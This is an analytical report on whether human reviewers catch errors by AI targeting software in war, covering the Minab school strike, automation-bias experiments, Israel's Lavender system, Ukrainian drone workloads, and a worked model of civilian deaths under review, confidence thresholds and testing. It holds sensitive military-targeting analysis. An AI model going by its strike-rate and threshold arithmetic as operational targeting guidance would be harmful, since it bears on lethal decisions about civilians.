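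A recent satellite image would probably have helped. It could not have shown who was in the classrooms, but a separate entrance and a playground would have given a careful analyst reason to doubt the label, as would the note from 2019. The school also operated openly, so planners did not need secret intelligence to identify it. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

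The people most likely to ask for such a check were the command's specialists in reducing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping where civilians live and gather. Cuts had reduced their team from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's specialists reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts. It might not have if the reviewer had only consulted the same database.

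Live video is a less certain remedy. A drone over Minab might have shown children in the playground, and an operator who saw them could have objected. If the children were all in class, the operator would have seen a quiet building where one was expected. Military Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge but thought the missiles had almost certainly been sent to given coordinates. A person asked only to confirm that the building matched those coordinates would have correctly said yes.

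Software may be able to make some of the missing checks. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Nobody has published a test of whether it would have caught the one in this case. That would depend on whether it could read the analyst's note or a newer image. The Pentagon has not released its own findings either. In October 2026, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

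## Whether human review catches machine errors

Palantir's new function uses software to check people's work, whereas the usual argument for keeping a human in the loop depends on a person checking the software. That argument assumes that someone who can tell a farmer from a fighter will also notice when software has mistaken one for the other. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions on pilots and doctors since at least the early 1990s, and more recently on people choosing simulated targets.

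### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it or against one's own evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment in which pilots dealt with an engine fire in a simulator. When an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, three quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

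Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people fail to look at contrary evidence within reach, and strong when they see that evidence but follow the machine anyway. Someone who never looked may need more time or a prompt, while someone who saw the evidence and still followed the machine needs to know better how reliable it is. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American operators of Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame an established practice of relying on the automatic settings, so the operators' own bias was only part of the cause.

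Automation bias can also lead a crew to miss people the software has missed. If the software normally marks everyone near a target, the crew may stop searching the rest of the picture and overlook an unmarked child.

The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's answer despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own. The crew of the *Vincennes* did something like this when they shot down an airliner that their computers correctly showed climbing. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious is therefore not enough. A reviewer who rejects every suggested target will catch every false alarm but make the weapon useless. A reviewer who ignores a correct warning about civilians may kill them.

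Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors when the software is more accurate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to study the next one closely. An army that measures what proportion of errors its reviewers catch with this year's software can't assume they will catch the same proportion when errors become rarer.

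### A reviewer who sees only what the machine selected

Suppose software searches video of a town and shows an operator twenty close-up pictures, each labelled "armed man". The operator can reject pictures that look wrong, but cannot notice the children across the road if the close-ups leave them out. The label also leads the operator to expect an armed man, which can lead to the same confirmation bias that misled the crews at Kunduz and Kabul.

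Even in the close-ups, the operator is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the software. If an operator mistakes one farmer in ten for a fighter in ordinary pictures of farmers, and the software wrongly marks 100 farmers, the operator might mistake 50 of them for fighters rather than the ten that this rate would suggest. The software marked these farmers because something in the pictures resembled a rifle, perhaps a blurred spade, and the same blur may fool the operator.

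An independent check needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a view from another angle, an intercepted call or a report from someone who knows the street. A second look at the same picture can still catch an obvious mistake, like a combine harvester labelled as a tank. It is much less likely to catch an error when the picture is misleading or omits a crucial fact, as may have happened with the old satellite image at Minab.

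### Advice from a robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people follow a machine's advice in a simulated drone war. At each of twelve places, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a tick for enemies and half with a wavy line for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

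The robot's advice was random, but participants were not told this. The robot had told them only that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. During the task, participants did not learn whether they or the robot had been right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

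The first experiment used university students, who met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second used American adults online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
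| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, people were right less often after the robot disagreed with them than if they had tossed a coin. The robot was guessing, so when it contradicted someone who was usually right, it was usually wrong. Anyone who always switched to its answer would have been right in only about 35 per cent of those cases. Over the whole task, accuracy fell about half as much as it did after disagreements, because the robot disagreed only half the time and people almost always kept their answers when it agreed.

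The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine gave its answer in a text box, which is closer to what targeting software does, people reversed 65.1 per cent of the identifications it disputed. They were somewhat less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm people may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to spare them. That would give civilians some protection, but far too little to rely on.

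"Overtrust" may be a slightly harsh word for what the participants did, since an unsure person has some reason to defer to a machine built to process images. In principle, they could have worked out that the robot was guessing from how often it disagreed with them. If their mistakes are unrelated, someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should disagree with a guessing robot in half of all cases, and with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time in about a third. Over twelve places, that is six disagreements instead of four, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Without feedback, then, participants could not tell a useless adviser from a good one. Drone crews can face the same difficulty, because they often don't learn whom they killed.

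Holbrook and colleagues warn that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests on people with relevant training. Participants had to remember a symbol that was no longer on the screen, so they could not check their answers by looking again, as a drone operator usually can.

### Labels that made no clear difference

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports experiments for the Australian Army Research Centre in 2024. Officer cadets played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a rifle or a camera or, in another series, with a gun or a phone. Some clips carried a text label like those machine vision produces, either right or wrong, which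 the cadets could check against the video. Other clips had no label. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and to spare anyone who produced a camera or phone.

Fifty-four cadets watched clear video. When the labels seemed to have no effect, the researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

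The object the person held mattered far more. In clear video, the researchers' statistical model estimated a 93.7 per cent chance that a cadet would decide correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle. When an unusually shaped camera replaced the rifle, the chance fell to 32.1 per cent. In blurred video, it fell from 87.3 to 19.6 per cent. The model therefore predicted that most cadets would shoot the person with the camera.

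These figures are for clips with wrong labels, but the model showed no significant improvement when the labels were right. So the cadets made little use of correct labels in the cases where they most needed them. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. This was reasonable, since half the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, but it left them relying on their own reading of misleading footage.

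The cadets were also still very confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred video than with clear. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take the cadets' preference for their own judgement as support for keeping a human in the loop. But the video result is evidence against doing so, because a confident reviewer who misreads an object will also overrule software that has read it correctly.

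### Why the two studies may differ

Part of the difference could be chance. The 27 cadets who watched blurred video made 12 decisions each, or about 108 for each kind of label, so differences of around 12 percentage points can arise by chance. For the 54 cadets in the first round, chance can produce differences of about 8 points. The Australian study therefore doesn't rule out a modest effect of the labels, but an effect as large as the 18-point fall in Holbrook's first experiment would probably have shown up.

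Differences between the tasks probably explain more. Holbrook's robot and the Australian labels were each right about half the time, but the cadets could see when a label contradicted a visible rifle, so they discovered that the software was unreliable. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's answer only with a fading memory. The cadets also had some military training and said they felt little urgency.

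Reviewers can miss a machine's error even when they can see the evidence themselves. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read breast scans with the help of AI that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80 per cent to about 22 per cent among less experienced radiologists, and from nearly 80 to 45 per cent among very experienced ones. The signs of cancer on a scan can be faint enough for an expert to doubt what he sees. Drone video of a distant person holding something narrow is probably more like a breast scan than a clear clip of a man with a rifle.

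Horowitz and Kahn tested many more people, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They changed 23 per cent of their answers. This figure isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's 58.3 per cent, because it includes cases in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice would contradict participants about half the time, so if nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, they gave way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

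Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance that people changed their answer was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. A change could make an answer better or worse, so these figures measure the adviser's influence, not how often people made mistakes. Even so, a short introductory course on AI might make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting its errors.

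Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy, West Point. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as 702 civilians of similar age and education. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which hardly affected the civilians. The researchers think military education may explain this, but say they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets had less reason to change their minds.

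### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli media outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported on how Israel's army reviewed the people its Lavender system marked as suspected militants in Gaza. According to Common Dreams, their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites *The Guardian*'s figure of 37,000 potential targets.

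One officer said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the person was male. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them, even though it knew that the system made what the officers regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection to militant groups.

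If this account is right, the check would catch a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, whereas half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours. An error rate of 10 per cent across the list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the reports do not show that the rate held throughout or that the army attacked everyone on the list.

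The army disputes the account, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. An Israeli intelligence officer had earlier said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to the same article. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required.

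Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks what analysis follows the machine's initial screening. An army can order independent examinations while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on a name. The explanation about certainty doesn't remove the problem either, because if commanders accept weaker evidence, the list grows longer and includes more people who are not fighters, leaving reviewers with more errors to find.

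Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On this view, whoever set the pace is mainly at fault, and training analysts to be more sceptical would not give them time to act on their doubts.

### The workload in Ukraine

The Cipher Brief asks whether exhausted analysts can do more than rubber-stamp the 12,000 detections that Ukraine's Avengers platform can produce in a week, but it does not report how long they spend on each one or how many they reject.

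A large army could provide enough people to review 12,000 detections properly. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. At half an hour each, they would take 150 people a week. Five minutes may be enough to check a tank in a trench, though not a man beside a lorry.

Finding these people is harder in an army short of soldiers. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Those who remain have to do more work on less sleep.

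The article also argues that when many drones attack at once, requiring approval for each interception could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is plausible because a drone may arrive before an operator can respond. The argument supports letting software intercept drones without approval, but it doesn't justify keeping nominal approval for attacks on people.

### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs enough time to go back to the evidence. Some targets need more time than others, so an average of two minutes is not reassuring if every target gets two minutes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over routine work and leave people more time for decisions such as whether an attack is lawful. That happens only if commanders use the saved time for review instead of for more targets. Reviewers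 can also make mistakes when they have time. The Australian cadets had 20 seconds of clear video and still misread the camera.

The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the software, including a view of the whole scene and the intelligence behind the suggestion. To know when to defer to the software, the reviewer needs its record in similar places and weather as well as its confidence score.

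Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants chose an answer before the robot spoke, and they still switched to the robot's answer in most disagreements. Deciding first would help more if reviewers could not quietly change their answers afterwards. The system could record both answers and send every disagreement to another person with different sources. This would delay some strikes and lose some lawful targets.

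Spotting an error can prevent a death only if the reviewer can stop the strike. At Uruzgan, the analysts who reported children could reach the ground force only through the Predator's crew, who played down signs that the convoy was harmless. A reviewer should be able to refuse a strike because of doubt, without having to prove that the person is a civilian. Refusing should also take the same effort as approving. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written report to a superior, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve.

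Records of refusals can help show whether human reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose 10 per cent of the software's suggestions are wrong and reviewers refuse 1 per cent of all suggestions. Even if every refusal is justified, the reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors. Reviewers with a higher refusal rate may still be refusing correct suggestions, so somebody has to investigate a sample of both the refused and the accepted targets.

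An army can also add known mistakes to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, as airport security services do with false images of weapons in X-ray scans. Reviewers then see errors often enough to keep looking for them, even when the software makes very few of its own. In the dispute over Lavender, the number of names analysts rejected and the time they spent on each would be better evidence than the army's rules or one officer's memory.

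## When a human check lowers civilian deaths: the arithmetic

An army that plants known mistakes in its reviewers' queue can measure what share the reviewers catch. The number of civilians the reviewers save also depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how many civilians it examines. A simple model with invented figures shows how these numbers combine.

### The model

Suppose software examines N people in drone video of an area. A share c of them are civilians and the rest are fighters. The software wrongly selects a fraction f of the civilians for attack, and a reviewer stops a fraction q of those errors. If every attack kills its target and nobody else, then:

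Civilians attacked = N × c × f × (1 − q)

The formula multiplies f by (1 − q) because a civilian dies only if the software and the reviewer both make a mistake. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the possible combinations for a weapon that either the operator or the machine can stop. A fighter escapes if either of them mistakes him for a protected person. A second check therefore spares more civilians but also lets more fighters escape.

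In this example, 90 per cent of the 1,000 people in a city are civilians and the rest are fighters. The software wrongly selects 5 per cent of the civilians and correctly selects 90 per cent of the fighters, so it selects 45 civilians and 90 fighters. The reviewer stops 80 per cent of the wrong selections but also refuses 10 per cent of the correct ones, which leaves 9 civilians and 81 fighters as targets. The table compares this city with a front where only 1 per cent of the people are civilians.

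| | City | Nearly empty front |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians examined | 900 | 10 |
| Fighters examined | 100 | 990 |
| Civilians attacked without review | 45 | 0.5 |
| Civilians attacked with review | 9 | 0.1 |
| Fighters attacked without review | 90 | 891 |
| Fighters attacked with review | 81 | 802 |

Half a civilian means one civilian in every two searches of this size.

These results depend heavily on the reviewer. If the reviewer mostly defers to the software and stops only 30 per cent of its errors, 31.5 civilians die in the city instead of 9. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Even if that is true, the number of civilians spared depends on how many errors those humans stop.

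The effect of a human check also depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes a human in the loop, whose inaction stops the attack, from a human on the loop, whose inaction lets it proceed. Suppose the reviewer in the city has time for only half of the 135 selections. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks 4.5 civilians and 40.5 fighters, because nobody approves the rest. With a human on the loop, it attacks 27 civilians and 85.5 fighters. Overworking the reviewer therefore mainly means that fewer fighters are attacked if the reviewer is in the loop, but that more civilians die if the reviewer is on the loop.

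### The effect of the civilian share

The software is equally good in both places, but its selections are much less reliable in the city. There, 45 of its 135 selections are civilians, or one in three. On the front, the figure is about one in 1,800. The general formula, with s for the share of fighters that the software finds, is:

Share of selections that are fighters = s(1 − c) ÷ [s(1 − c) + fc]

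This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to people flagged by surveillance systems, and calls the danger of ignoring the population's make-up the "base-rate trap". An army would make this mistake if it tested software at the front, found that nearly everyone it selected was a fighter, and expected the same in a city.

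The reviewer's effect also depends on the civilian share. In the city, review spares 36 civilians and loses 9 fighters, or four civilians for each fighter. On the front, it spares 0.4 of a civilian and loses 89 fighters, or about 223 fighters for each civilian. With these error rates, the reviewer spares one civilian for each fighter lost when about 69 per cent of the people are civilians.

A commander might reasonably do without a reviewer at the front if the estimate that 1 per cent of the people there are civilians is right. But if families have fled into the area and the share is now 30 per cent, the unreviewed weapon will kill 15 civilians instead of the expected 0.5. A reviewer would reduce that to 3. Reviewers are therefore useful partly because they protect against a wrong estimate of who is there, and this protection matters most where people are on the move.

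At the other extreme, a good reviewer may not be enough. If 99 per cent of the people are civilians, the weapon attacks about 10 civilians and 8 fighters even after review. An army that wants to avoid this must either get better evidence before the search begins or give up the search.

### When the reviewer could go

Suppose the army wants to use better software without a reviewer. In the same area, with the same number of people, civilians are no worse off only if the new software's error rate is at most f × (1 − q). In the example, that is 5 per cent × 0.2, or 1 per cent. The new software can make at most one fifth as many errors as the old software, because there is no longer a reviewer to catch the other four fifths.

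If the old reviewer stopped only 30 per cent of the errors, the limit rises to 3.5 per cent. Bad review therefore makes it easier to justify removing the reviewer, although the review may have been bad because the army never gave the reviewer enough time. An army should first find out what share of errors a properly supported reviewer would catch and use that figure for q.

The estimate of q is uncertain. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. The break-even error rate is then between about 0.7 and 1.4 per cent, and a cautious army would use the lower figure.

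Meeting the limit shows only that civilians are no worse off than under the old arrangement. New software with a 1 per cent error rate and no reviewer would still attack 9 civilians in the city. Keeping a reviewer who still caught 80 per cent of the errors would reduce that to 1.8. Even if the reviewer became complacent because errors were now rare, and caught only 30 per cent, the number would fall to 6.3. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions, so an army that can feasibly keep the reviewer should compare the new software alone with the new software under review, as well as with last year's arrangement.

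That comparison also has to account for the confidence threshold. Review in the city reduces the number of fighters attacked from 90 to 81. The army could instead raise the threshold until the software selected only 81 fighters, then count the civilians it still selected. If there were 9 or fewer, the stricter threshold would do at least as well as the reviewer. If there were 20, the reviewer would be worth keeping, because they would be using information the software had missed.

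### More strikes

Better software can lead to more civilian deaths in total if it lets an army attack much more often. Suppose new software halves the error rate in the city to 2.5 per cent but lets the army examine 10,000 people in the time it used to take to examine 1,000. With the same reviewer, the number of civilians attacked rises from 9 to 45, because the error rate halves while the number of people examined grows tenfold.

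In practice the reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of errors, because the software now selects 1,125 people instead of 135. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 94 hours instead of 11. If the army doesn't add staff and that share falls to 30 per cent, about 158 civilians die.

A tenfold increase is plausible. CSIS says Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, finds that American and Israeli forces hit about twice as many targets in the first days as Israel did at the start of its bombardment of Gaza in 2023. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the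 White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and called all of them legitimate. Nobody has published the real percentage of mistakes, but 1 per cent would mean about 130 mistaken attacks.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept with Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

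Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. Neither change can be attributed to Maven. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before, and analysts there soon stopped using the early software. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept itself considers it almost impossible to isolate AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

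A supporter of the software could reply that deaths per strike are the fairer measure, since each strike may help end the war sooner. That can be a good reason to accept more strikes. But a lower error rate alone doesn't show that fewer civilians will die, and anyone who claims fewer will die also has to say how many strikes there will be.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An army with too few reviewers could let the software attack when its confidence score is high and have a person review the other cases. The underlying method, which engineers call selective prediction, withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow.

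Having a person check only the answers in which a model is least confident can work well on familiar material. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a language model on 1,218 text questions, of which it got 89 (7.3 per cent) wrong. Among the 80 per cent of answers in which it was most confident, only 2.6 per cent were wrong. The other fifth contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a person who checked only that fifth could have corrected most of them.

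In the city example, suppose the reviewer sees the 54 least confident of the 135 selections, and these include 36 of the 45 civilians. The reviewer stops 80 per cent of those 36 errors and misses about 7. The reviewer never sees the other 9 civilians, whom the software selected with high confidence, so about 16 die, compared with 45 without any review and 9 when the reviewer checks everyone. The reviewer now has two and a half times as long for each case, but even catching 95 per cent of the referred errors would leave about 11 civilians dead.

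How much doubt justifies a human check depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the threshold from the burden of review and the reviewer's error rate. In a simpler version for the example here, review is worthwhile for any selected target with more than an 11 per cent chance of being a civilian, if the commander would let one fighter go to spare one civilian. If the commander would let ten fighters go, the threshold falls to about 1.2 per cent. These thresholds show only when review is worthwhile, and they do not make it lawful to attack someone whose status remains in doubt.

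The method fails when the software gives wrong answers high confidence scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean pictures, confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. As the pictures got worse, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of answers fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. Across the damaged pictures, about 10 per cent of answers were wrong but confident. Under the heaviest cloud, the models averaged only 15 per cent accuracy and were still overconfident.

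If confidence scores in the city are unrelated to errors, the 54 cases sent to the reviewer will contain only a proportional share of the errors, or 18, and about 31 civilians will die. If most of the errors have high scores, as they might when the software has to classify an unfamiliar farm tool, the reviewer may see only 5 of the 45 errors, and 41 civilians will die. The army would have no warning, because the number of cases sent for review could stay the same.

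Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the scores beforehand using clean pictures, but this made almost no difference under cloud. They suggest using other signals, such as whether the model's internal description of a picture is unlike those from its training, but leave open whether this would work. An army could also send cases to a person based on the circumstances, for instance whenever the drone is over a new area or snow has fallen, without relying on the software to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

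A reviewer's errors also depend on which predictions the software shows. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers hid 28 of a model's 135 diagnostic predictions from clinicians, choosing those on which the model was usually wrong. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more cases of illness. A drone crew might similarly overlook a child if the software hid a doubtful warning that someone was there. Software should therefore show possible civilians at a much lower level of confidence than possible targets.

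### How many tests it takes

Before relying on a low error rate, somebody has to show that the software achieves it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, give the number of trials that a system must pass without a single failure:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

R is the share of trials that the system has to get right, and C is the required level of confidence. For an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, R is 0.999 and C is 0.95, which gives 2,995 trials without an error. Software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For the 1 per cent limit in the city example, 299 trials are enough.

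In each trial, testers have to show the software a civilian and check that it doesn't select that person for attack. Software that never selects anyone would pass, so they also have to check how many fighters it finds. If the software makes one error, testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Even software with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error.

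Kalra and Paddock call the error-free figure a lower bound and note that better systems are harder to assess because they fail so rarely. They calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years. Collecting 3,000 pictures of civilians may be harder than it seems, because the trials count only if they are independent and representative. For example, 3,000 frames of the same farmer are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

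Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. In one example, software recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats will report 86 per cent. With the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent, so neither tester's figure, though correctly calculated, matches what a German customer would experience.

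The same thing could happen with civilians. Suppose software never selects people with empty hands but wrongly selects 2 per cent of people carrying tools. In a test of 3,000 civilians, of whom only 30 carry tools, it has a 55 per cent chance of making no errors. In a farming village where half the people carry tools, its error rate will be 1 per cent, ten times the rate the test seemed to support. To make separate claims for tool carriers, snow or night, testers need about 3,000 trials for each.

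A new version of the software makes some of the old test results unreliable. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, an article about self-driving cars, points out that developers will revise the software long before they finish a billion-mile test. It recommends limited use with careful tracking, and withdrawing cars that have too many accidents. This is sensible for cars, whose accidents usually come to light, but much less reassuring for drones, because an army that doesn't find out whom it has killed can't tell when to withdraw its drones.

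Human reviewers should face the same standard of proof. The planted errors used to test them have to resemble the mistakes the software makes in the field, because a test with obvious errors would overstate how many real mistakes reviewers catch.

### What the model leaves out

The formula is easy to misuse when people and software make the same errors. In the earlier example of farmers wrongly marked as fighters, the operator misjudged one farmer in ten in ordinary pictures but half of those the software had already marked as fighters. Setting q at 90 per cent, the operator's accuracy on ordinary pictures, would predict 4.5 deaths in the city, but the correct q is 50 per cent, which gives 22.5. At Minab, any reviewer who consulted the planners' database would have seen the same outdated record, so q could have been close to zero for that target.

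The model also counts every error as one death, so it treats a mistaken attack on a lone farmer the same as one on a full school, which may kill more than a hundred people. An army could meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and still kill more civilians than before if its rare errors mostly hit crowded buildings. The army should therefore weight each error by the number of people likely to die, and require stronger evidence before attacking anything that might be a school or a shelter.

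The formula leaves out bystanders, yet CNA found that only about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification. Suppose each strike in the city also kills half a bystander on average. Review then reduces bystander deaths from 67.5 to 45, simply by reducing strikes from 135 to 90. Software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would still make 90 strikes and kill 45 bystanders. If a reviewer can see bystanders and stop a strike because of them, removing that reviewer causes deaths that the break-even rule doesn't count.

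The last omitted factor is a reason for fewer checks. A fighter whom the reviewer wrongly spares may go on to kill civilians, for instance by firing rockets at a town. In the city, review saves 36 civilians and lets 9 fighters go, so it saves lives overall unless those fighters later kill more than four civilians each, on average. On the nearly empty front, one civilian death for every 223 fighters let go would cancel the benefit. If those fighters are artillery crews within range of a town, review could easily lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents.

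But a refused target isn't always lost, since the crew may keep watching and attack an hour later with better evidence. According to CNA, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan began changing their procedures in 2009 to protect civilians, and then caused fewer civilian casualties over time with no apparent harm to their missions. An army can also excuse almost any strike by saying it might save lives, because nobody can observe what the person killed would have done. But someone could track a sample of refused targets and record how many later attacked civilians.

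## Why orders and intent matter as much as eyesight

In calculations of how many civilians human review saves, a civilian counts as saved once the reviewer recognises the software's mistake. This is true only if the reviewer wants to spare civilians or has orders to do so. Orders also affect what the reviewer needs to see before firing.

CNA reports that early in the war in Afghanistan, American forces often attacked on grounds of self-defence against people who seemed hostile, because the enemy wore no uniform. In July 2002 an AC-130 crew saw gunfire from the ground at Deh Rawud and attacked what turned out to be a wedding party. Under a rule of self-defence, the crew needed only to see shooting that looked like a threat. If they had been required to find out who was shooting and why, they might not have attacked.

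### Afghanistan after 2009

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan tried several times to reduce civilian deaths by changing its orders. In 2005, at President Hamid Karzai's request, it adopted rules for approving operations. It issued a directive on the use of force in 2007 and rewrote it in 2008. According to CNA, these orders didn't stop the worst incidents. In May 2009 an American attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, according to the US. The Afghan government's estimate was far higher.

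General Stanley McChrystal, who took command the next month, told his officers that civilian deaths could lose them the war. His directive of July 2009 restricted air attacks on houses, though troops could still call for them in self-defence if they had no other option. Planners also began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that a unit under fire would be less likely to need a bomb. Surveillance crews spent more time learning what people in an area normally did. The American military gave every soldier going to Afghanistan a handbook based on real incidents.

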